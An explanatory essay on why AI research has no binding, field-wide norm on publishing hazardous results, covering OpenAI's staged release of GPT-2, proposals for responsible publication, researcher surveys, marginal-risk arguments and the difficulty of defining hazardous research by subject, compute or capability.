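# Why AI Has No Binding, Field-Wide Rules on Publishing Hazardous Research

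## What would a binding publication norm be, and what does AI have instead?

A publication norm is a shared rule about what research results to release, to whom, when and in how much detail. Every science has such norms, and most favour openness because scientists cannot check or build on work they cannot see. AI has been unusually open, with researchers routinely posting their papers and software online for free. Some sciences also have norms that favour restraint when results could help someone do serious harm. AI researchers have debated such a norm since at least 2018 and have tried several voluntary versions, but the field still has no rule that covers everyone in it and penalises publishing hazardous work.

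### What researchers can release

An AI project produces several things that its makers can publish or keep private. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes most of them and draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community.

- The idea: that a certain method works, or that a certain ability is within reach. One sentence can carry it.
- The paper, typically about eight pages, which explains the method and reports the tests. Authors submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious in the field, and often post it online at the same time.
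- The code that runs the experiment. Shevlane compares it to a biologist's lab notebook, since it lets others reproduce the result.
- The training data: the text, images or other examples from which the model learned.
- The model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it without paying for the training again.

Risk tends to rise with each step from releasing the paper to releasing the weights, because each step leaves the recipient less work. The order is only approximate, since someone with enough skill and computing power can start from the paper and build the rest. A laboratory that publishes its method but withholds its weights therefore mostly delays such people, and the length of the delay depends on the cost of training.

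Shevlane also points out that AI researchers who post model weights release a working system, whereas most scientists publish descriptions, such as a biologist's report of a new beetle. These systems spread around the world with what Shevlane calls "diplomatic immunity" because the field treats them as scientific knowledge.

Two terms recur in arguments about restraint. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes, but somebody could also use it to cause serious harm. Software that finds security flaws in other software is dual-use because a company can use it to repair its products and a criminal can use it to break in. An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Suppose that a mathematician or an AI system found a fast way to solve the problems that modern encryption relies on. The proof would be true, and publishing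 it could expose bank transactions and nuclear secrets. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes researchers who take that possibility seriously.

### What makes a norm binding

A publication norm binds a field when it meets three conditions. The rule is known, so researchers can tell before publishing whether it covers a result. Somebody can apply it to academic, corporate and independent researchers in all the main countries. Breaking it brings a penalty, such as a fine, a lost grant or prosecution.

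This standard is strict but allows for degrees. A rule may bind only one country, or only people who take a government's money. The standard excludes three things that resemble a binding norm. Advice may state a clear rule, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. A company can enforce its own policy on employees by dismissing them, but it can't enforce it on anyone else. Courts and fines back product laws, but these laws usually apply to the sale or use of a technology. Shevlane calls the creation and spread of new technologies, especially within science, "more of a Wild West".

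Posted model weights blur the line between research and product because they are both a research output and something people can use. That is one reason the European Union's AI Act provoked an argument about research. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) mentions the widespread debate over whether the Act might restrict open-source publication.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The best-known attempt at restraint concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI developed during 2018. Some of the company's reasons for restraint predated the model. In 2018 several of its staff, writing with academics at Oxford and Cambridge, asked in the report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay findings for security reasons. In its charter, from the same year, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

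Shevlane's interviews show how the decision came about. OpenAI staff passed around samples of the model's writing, including fake news about Brexit, and grew uneasy as the samples improved. One senior employee remembered people urging the company not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018, and said the company also wanted to make a symbolic break with the default of releasing everything while the stakes were still low. Then in January 2019 Google researchers wrote publicly that a related method might generate long, realistic articles, so OpenAI had to move first if it meant to set an example.

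On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), trained on 8 million web pages. The company released a technical paper, a much smaller version with 117 million parameters, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI said it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue.

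A day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers. Some thought the model was nothing special, and others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

In May OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and called its approach "staged release", which means releasing a model or result in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. It shared the two larger versions privately with selected partners in AI and security. In August it publicly released a version with 774 million parameters, along with a legal agreement that other organisations could copy for sharing models. By then, four universities and institutes were studying the full model. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2,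 and it judged coordination "difficult, but possible".

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November with code, weights and several findings, Synced (2019) reported. Readers in a Cornell survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the August version's 6.72, so the last step seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on detection alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Although other organisations had released larger models since August, OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

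The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or propagandists may have had little use for its uneven prose. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. Later years showed that this kind of restraint is short-lived when costs fall. By 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for around $20.

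The staged release met none of the three conditions for a binding norm. OpenAI listed the factors it had weighed, such as ease of use and the likelihood of replication, but it set no threshold that another laboratory could apply. It controlled only its own copy, while others were reproducing the model. Anyone who published an equivalent risked disapproval at most. Even so, the example had some influence. Hugging Face, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and AI21 Labs all held back larger versions of their own systems.

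That pull did not become a rule. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. The board would have put that decision in outside hands, but only for developers who had already chosen to stage a release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reported that there was still no standard time frame for staged releases. It also described how easily they can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

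### From an example to advice

Twelve days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) argued that the field should stop disputing that one decision and agree on principles for future ones. Crootof, a law professor, observed that only a few of the many ethical guidelines then appearing for AI accepted that limited release might ever be appropriate. Her main argument is that principles agreed in advance offer some protection against self-interest. Political and market incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant, diffuse risks, so researchers who judge each case as it comes will lean towards their own interest, possibly without noticing.

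Crootof thought that OpenAI had focused too narrowly on deliberate misuse and bias, and offered ten factors to weigh. They include whether harm could come from accidents or slow changes to social structures as well as malice, who would suffer, how likely and lasting the harm would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the victims would find out, and what society would lose if the work stayed private.

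Crootof considered two difficulties. The first is that a company might cite danger as a pretext for keeping a commercial secret. She answered that openness takes many forms. A laboratory can describe what a system does and explain why it is withholding the rest, and critics can then publicly challenge a weak explanation. This seems only partly convincing, because outsiders who cannot run a model have little to test the explanation against. Many researchers made that complaint about GPT-2. The second difficulty is that nobody can take back a release. Considered alone, this would always favour secrecy, but Crootof warned that such a strong precaution would also block useful work.

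She left open who should do the weighing, with options ranging from the research team itself to an international organisation, and suspected that the field might need several bodies. She looked to peer review, grant conditions, tax incentives and legal liability to get a norm adopted, and accepted that compliance with any norm is limited. She argued for establishing a shared rule first and institutions later.

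The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil-society groups, did much of the follow-up. It had begun working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two for each of three audiences.

Individual researchers should report more in their papers, namely their contribution and motive, the likely consequences for society and the computing power used. They should also make discussing consequences a normal part of their work. Research leaders should review possible harms earlier in a project and commend staff who point them out. Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how seriously authors have engaged with consequences, and set up a separate process for papers that look risky, with experts from several disciplines. Only this separate process comes close to controlling publication,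 because the experts could suggest cutting passages, staging the release or giving the code only to vetted people.

The Partnership called its paper a first step and a basis for discussion, and attached no penalty to ignoring its advice. A conference that adopted the advice could mark a paper down, and NeurIPS had already required statements of broader impact in 2020, but the Partnership noted that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review. It also had a reason to be wary of penalties, since authors will disclose fewer dangers if reviewers reject papers for the dangers they disclose. And it saw no consensus on which research is risky, so the field also lacks a known rule.

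### Where things stand in 2026

AI researchers take voluntary precautions inconsistently, even when the danger is obvious. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a clear case of dual-use research. Authors acknowledged possible misuse in 57% of the papers and reported any countermeasure in only 15%. About 43% of the papers came without code, but their authors did not give security as the reason.

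The hardest recent cases come from cryptography, where AI systems have begun to produce results that bear on the safety of encryption. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published four papers by an internal model, one of which described a new way for a future quantum computer to attack two encryption standards. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the company had first shown the results to a newly formed panel of cryptographers for pre-publication review, an assessment of possible harms before a result comes out. The panel found that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, beyond the reach of any conceivable machine, though it expected improvements to the attack.

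OpenAI took a different course. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Google kept a quantum-computing result secret to prevent misuse, but this backfired, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. Each company followed its own judgement, and none could hold the others to it. Outsiders also can't tell how much is being held back. Basu and Sabin report that, days before Anthropic's papers appeared, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were sitting on cryptographic "bombshells".

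Some proposals are firmer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would let researchers withhold a hazardous result only after a committee had reviewed the decision. The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, all named in the publication. This is meant to stop researchers from using "hazard" as a cover for selective secrecy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes much further and would require high-risk organisations and researchers to submit results to official authorities before publication. It cites as precedents the American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and allow the government to suppress patent applications. Of all these schemes, it comes closest to meeting the three conditions because it has a rule and an authority to apply it. It is still only a proposal,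 and many states would have to adopt it before it covered the field.

There are several competing explanations for why AI has no binding publication norm. Researchers may disagree too much about what is hazardous to write a rule at all. Or they may agree on the clear cases but be unable to define them in advance, because the same general-purpose method can be used for medicine, advertising and fraud. Enforcement may be the obstacle, since the field spans universities, companies and countries with no common authority over them. Researchers also compete for priority, the credit for making a discovery public first, and a rule that delays publication puts that credit at risk. Companies already keep secrets for commercial reasons, which may weaken the demand for a common rule. Neither companies nor governments gain much from restraint if a rival publishes the same result a month later. The law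 may also be an obstacle, especially where constitutions limit prior restraint, a government order that forbids publication in advance. And AI may not yet have had the kind of disaster that puts a danger on the political agenda.

Nuclear physics, biology, cryptography, computer security and clinical trials faced many of the same obstacles, and each developed some form of control, though the controls varied greatly in strength. Physicists ended up with a binding norm despite plenty of disagreement and rivalry, so anyone who attributes AI's lack of one to either obstacle has to explain why it didn't prevent one in physics.

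## Do AI researchers agree on what should be withheld?

The simplest explanation for the lack of a field-wide norm is probably that researchers disagree about which results are hazardous. They do disagree, but much more about what to withhold than about whether to discuss the question before publishing.

### Surveys on review and sharing

The best evidence is a 2019 survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. OpenAI was then partway through its staged release of GPT-2.

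In the survey, 59% of respondents agreed that machine-learning institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat), while 33% disagreed. The survey defined this review as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication when work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to publish parts of the work.

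The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of a project. Each respondent rated three of the seven, chosen at random, so fewer than 180 people rated each part. Of those asked, 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of the methods every time, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

The other 78% would not necessarily withhold models. The average rating for trained models was 3.46 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 means researchers are encouraged to share and 4 means they need a very strong reason not to. The question also didn't mention hazard, so some respondents may have been thinking about cost or privacy.

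Researchers who support review may still disagree about what to withhold. Two laboratories could each hold the hour-long discussion about the same model and reach opposite decisions on releasing it. There is a hint of this gap in the survey, where respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it more priority, were more likely to support review but no less keen on sharing. Background seems to matter too. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave the trained model an average of 4.04, against 3.16 for those who took theirs in North America. A field-wide rule would have to cover both groups, though the survey included only 45 people from the first and 34 from the second.

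The answers are now seven years old, and no later survey seems to have repeated the questions. The nearest substitutes date from 2022 and cover natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked 327 active authors whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. 59% said yes, according to *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023). This is closer to a view on withholding, but each respondent had to decide what "easily" meant.

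Kaffee and colleagues' survey received only 48 complete responses. Of these respondents, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, yet the most common answer to how they prevented misuse, at 31.8%, was that they took no steps. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that AI experts in a more recent poll were split on whether to ban future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. A single poll is weak evidence about the whole field, however.

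*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined published papers on the security of language systems and found that their authors also differed widely over what counted as harm. Most papers did not mention misuse. Concern was highest among authors writing about backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in a model, and lowest among those writing about adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model.

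These results only partly support the idea that AI lacks binding rules because researchers disagree about what should be withheld. A field can require review without deciding in advance what should be withheld, and a majority backed something like that in 2019. AI has no binding rule of that kind either, so disagreement about what to withhold can't be the only reason.

### A strong norm in the other direction

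AI researchers share a norm that favours openness in publication. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites a boycott, as well as conferences that were adopting open review and demanding code and data.

In 2018 the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge its readers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a petition whose signatories promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (Retraction Watch, 2018) counted 2,160 signatures between a Saturday evening and the following Tuesday morning. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) put the total at about 3,000 by 15 May. The petition cited the 2001 resignation of the *Machine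 Learning Journal*'s editorial board, whose members left together to start a free journal. Dietterich considered the free journal the most prestigious in the field.

The boycott shows that AI researchers can act together within days without direction from any authority, which counts against any claim that they are too scattered or individualistic to keep a common rule. But it was an easy case. It concerned one named journal, so everyone knew what would break the promise, and signatories gave up little because they had good free places to publish. A promise to withhold hazardous results would have neither advantage. The boycott also bound only the people who signed it, and the journal launched anyway in January 2019, according to Petrowicz's report for the publisher, *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* (2019).

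The boycott was about who can read a paper after it is published, so someone could sign the petition and still think that some papers should never be published. But where openness is a strong habit, anyone who withholds something is expected to explain why. That habit has lasted. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that between 85% and 90% of respondents supported partly or fully open reviewing policies.

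Some documents that urge caution call for both restriction and openness without reconciling the two. Whittlestone and Ovadya found that one principle of the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI, recommends restricting access when dangerous misuse is likely, while another says that AI research should remain open to all. They attribute much of the dispute over GPT-2 to different beliefs about how serious the risks of openness and of secrecy are, whether withholding works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. People who expected rapid progress in 2019 have turned out to be right, but the first two questions remain open.

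### Weighing a single result

Whether withholding research works depends partly on who would gain more from its publication, attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this the offence-defence balance in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Their framework considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science, so it is just one input to a decision about publication.

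Suppose a university team has built a system that copies a person's voice from a short recording. An optimist on the team wants to publish the paper, the code and the weights, while a pessimist wants to publish only the paper. Misuse is a real threat, as Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone.

**Would attackers get the knowledge anyway?** Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. The optimist argues that releasing a voice-faking system adds little because criminals are already faking voices. The pessimist replies that a few capable gangs are doing it and that most fraudsters could not build such a system. Shevlane and Dafoe side with the pessimist to the extent that they want researchers to consider all attackers, not just the most capable. They also reject the popular argument that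 some other team will soon publish the same thing. Every team can say this about every other, so they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Whether attackers can use published research depends on whether they follow the field and how much work the release leaves them to do. Publication most helps people who could apply a discovery but could not have made it. Releasing the model weights along with the paper increases the number of people who can do this. Optimists say a convincing fraud still takes planning and inside knowledge, while pessimists expect someone to turn the code into a simple app.

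**Can defenders fix the problem?** A release can warn defenders and let more people work on a solution, if one exists. The optimist expects other researchers to use the model to build detectors of fake voices. The pessimist notes that a detector would have to monitor telephone calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade it. The underlying weakness is people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody wants to eliminate.

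A fix spreads more easily if it needs one central change than if millions of people have to change their habits. The optimist is thinking of banks, which could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, while the pessimist is thinking of families and small firms, who would each have to learn to doubt a call from someone they know.

Both positions seem reasonable. The two colleagues disagree about facts that nobody has measured well, such as how many fraudsters could build their own system and how fast banks would react. Some of these facts could be studied, and the framework helps show which ones matter. But it assigns no weights to the factors, so the two could agree on every answer and still reach opposite conclusions.

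Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI systems imitate people, so misuse often exploits ordinary social life, which is much harder to fix than software.

### Arguments borrowed from computer security

Much of the argument over GPT-2 drew on reasoning from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field.

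Rowan Zellers was on the University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that generates fake news so that researchers can study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Zellers, summarise the case for publishing it: malicious people could easily build their own model, defenders need to understand an attack to prepare for it, and secrecy is a poor form of security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a similar model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in security research. Socher may have changed his mind about the danger, but he drew the same conclusion from opposite premises, so his commitment to openness seems to have come before his arguments for it.

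The reasoning works well for software. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. None of this is guaranteed for AI. For example, when the Grover team used their detector to filter out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining fakes were harder to catch unless the team retrained the detector on many new examples.

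AI researchers have no settled standard for what to withhold, so each side in a dispute can choose whichever analogy with another field suits it. Those fields have different standards. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer-security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, though Blaze had done nothing unusual by the standards of computer security. The comparison with computer security is strongest when an AI result concerns flaws in software, and much weaker for cloned voices or fake news.

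### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

More recent arguments mostly concern open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many people now judge them by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. A model that gives dangerous advice adds little risk if a web search gives the same advice.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this test to seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons, disinformation and scams. In most cases, past studies had not clearly assessed what open models added. Their proposed analysis has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

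1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of what releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues think the debate over open models was so contentious partly because different studies covered different steps in assessing the risk. One study might show that a model can help an attacker while another shows that existing defences would stop the attack, and both could be right. They say the evidence is weak for several kinds of misuse and that the risk will change as models and defences improve, but they don't conclude that open models are safe.

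The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so marginal risk remains mostly unmeasured. Even a good comparison at release would not settle how risky an open model is, because people can later alter the model and weaken its protections. It is also unclear how much risk open models will pose compared with closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that people facing this uncertainty tend to rely on what they already prioritise, such as innovation, security or the distribution of power.

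The main objection to marginal risk is that small increments add up. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, and developers accept any increase under two points, then ten models in a row will pass the test while the attacker's chance rises by ten points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that companies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already released. The definition that Kapoor and colleagues use allows either comparison, since it mentions both closed models and older technologies such as web search.

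GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that the comparison can weaken safety standards. If one company relaxes its precautions, the others may conclude that they can relax theirs without adding risk. They can be wrong even in the short run, because some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

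These objections seem right about rules but less persuasive about single decisions. A laboratory that acts alone in withholding the tenth model prevents only one point of added risk, which is what the marginal figure measures, whereas a rule for the whole field could have prevented all ten. People who disagree about marginal risk may therefore be answering different questions, and a publication norm addresses the one about the whole field.

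### How much harm do experts expect?

Experts also differ about how bad the harm could be. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The study defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. They gave AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance, or 12% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions.

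These numbers are high, but the experts disagreed a lot about priorities. When they each chose their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Concentration of power and disinformation followed close behind. Withholding research might reduce the danger from weapons and cyberattacks but concentrate power further, so experts who are equally alarmed could want opposite rules.

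Risk estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but Saeri and colleagues point out that one such tournament defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths, a much more extreme outcome than a $100 billion loss. Among the language researchers whom Michael and colleagues surveyed in 2022, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted a milder wording.

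Researchers could agree on how serious a threat is and still disagree about what to withhold. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a more serious threat increases both the harm of helping attackers and the benefit of warning defenders. Socher, for example, released a language model even though he called such models dangerous.

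## Can hazardous research be defined in advance when most AI methods are general-purpose?

Even if researchers agreed on which past results they should have withheld, a rule would still have to describe the future results it covers. Without a defined scope, authors can't tell whether the rule applies to them, and nobody can fairly punish them for guessing wrong. If the scope is too narrow, the rule misses hazardous work, and if it is too wide, the rule delays ordinary science. Setting the scope is unusually hard in AI because so much of the research concerns methods that work on almost any kind of data.

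The transformer is a good example of a general-purpose method. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) described a neural network design that compares every word in a passage with every other word at once, whereas most earlier designs read the words in order. They tested it on translating English into German and French, and on parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence). Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat every earlier system at translating into German. They posted their code, said they planned to try images, audio and video, and did not mention misuse.

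"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, a general-purpose network design, in 2017. It is hard to see what specific hazard the paper could have identified. GPT-2 used the same design less than two years later, and most of today's language models and many protein models use it too. The same equations describe a model that translates news reports and one that fakes them. A careful reviewer in 2017 might have noticed that the method was fast and general, but those were the reasons to publish it. A rule broad enough to cover this paper would have covered most good papers on network design.

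Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, name several of the difficulties. In the "composition problem", two results that look harmless become dangerous when combined. In the "slow drip problem", a field advances in such small steps that no single paper counts as hazardous. In the "conflation problem", a field's ordinary goal is also the hazard. For example, a program that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them. Ovadya and Whittlestone still think careful release could reduce harm by slowing misuse, so an imperfect definition of hazardous research may be worth having.

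There are four main ways to draw one: by subject, by computing power, by measured capability and by type of output.

### Lists of subjects

The simplest way to set a rule's scope is to list sensitive topics, as biology does with pathogens and experiments. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) discusses candidates for AI, including fake video and text, the analysis of personality, the manipulation of behaviour and the detection of software flaws. A list is easy to apply and fairly clear. For example, someone who has written a program that breaks into computers will know that the entry on software flaws applies.

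Lists go out of date, however. Hagendorff accepts that nobody can settle for all times and cultures which knowledge to forbid, and the paper's examples have aged. Hagendorff worried about websites where anyone could generate text with models such as Grover. A list based on those concerns would still restrict GPT-2, which people can now train cheaply, and would not have covered this year's results on encryption without a new entry.

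A list can also miss a dangerous tool whose subject is benign. The best-known case is a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues, described in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). A drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had software that proposed new molecules and penalised those likely to be toxic. When the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland asked the company to speak about possible misuse, its researchers prepared by reversing that one goal, so that the software favoured toxicity. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a known nerve agent.

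The researchers made none of these molecules, so the study doesn't show that the new ones would work or that an amateur could produce them. But it does show how little the benign tool differed from the harmful one. A list of hazardous research that included "chemical weapons design" would have missed the software, which was built to find safe medicines, while one that included "predicting toxicity" would have caught it along with a large part of pharmaceutical research, since chemists need the same knowledge to avoid poisons as to find them.

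The study is also evidence against relying on authors to classify their own work, because researchers who have never thought of a danger won't check a list for it. Urbina and colleagues had spent decades using computers to improve health, and wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

### Limits on computing power

Governments have preferred to set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models in this category have extra duties, such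 as testing them and reporting serious incidents. Neither the order nor the Act used its threshold to forbid publication.

Thresholds based on training compute are attractive because developers can estimate the figure before they start training, and two inspectors will get roughly the same answer. Computing power is also loosely connected with danger, because language models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that computing power is a less direct one. It recommends using compute thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

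The thresholds gradually become less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years (10²⁶ divided by 27). A model with the same abilities as one that once crossed both the American and European thresholds would then fall below both.

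A regulator could lower the compute threshold over time, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests, but nobody knows how fast to lower it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools estimates of efficiency gains in training and running models and puts them at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Over three years, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 3.5 at the low end of that range and about 430 at the high end. Each reduction would also bring more developers under regulation, especially as hardware gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

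The gains also arrive unevenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 computing levels, to the switch from an older design to transformers. Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, trained their larger model with about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one four-hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. A publication rule based on computing power would therefore not have covered their paper, although it has probably done more than any other to make computing power a worse measure.

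A threshold based on computing power would also miss many small, specialised models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether computing power predicts the risk of such tools at all. The American order set a lower threshold for biology to try to deal with this, but many biological models are far too small to reach even that.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, take the opposite view, calling computing power the most robust basis for controlling access. Anyone can copy algorithms and data, they argue, but an AI system that carries out research by itself needs a lot of hardware to run. This is a good argument for controlling who may use a powerful system through a monitored service, but it does little to support a publication norm, because a paper can spread without that hardware.

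### Tests of capability

A rule could instead cover any model with certain dangerous abilities, however its developers built it. This would include dangerous models efficient enough to fall below a computing threshold. Companies with the most advanced language models already test for dangerous biological abilities before release, so the approach is feasible for a well-funded laboratory.

It is less clear what the tests measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests provided limited information. A written test can't establish whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, and Epoch AI thought that studies of people doing physical work were probably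 necessary. It nevertheless considered Anthropic largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the risk was plausible. A plausible risk seems a reasonable basis for a company's decision about its own model, but a weak basis for penalising somebody else who interprets the same results differently.

Testing one model at a time can also miss risks that arise when tools are combined. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that general-purpose agents and specialised biological tools may together create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. A university might publish a protein-design program that only experts can operate, and a company might separately release an agent that knows little about proteins but can operate unfamiliar software well. Each could pass its own test. The capability standard needn't change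 as AI improves, but a passing result can become outdated when someone else releases a better agent.

A capability rule also can't be applied until there is a capability to test. When "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, any dangerous applications would have come from models that nobody had yet built. By the time there were such models to test, the method was already widely used.

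### Types of output

The remaining option is to restrict the form in which researchers release a result, whatever its subject. Hagendorff's scale of availability runs from an idea to a finished product. A rule might leave papers unrestricted but require review before anyone posts model weights. Authors would seldom be unsure whether it applied, because a paper is easy to distinguish from a file of weights.

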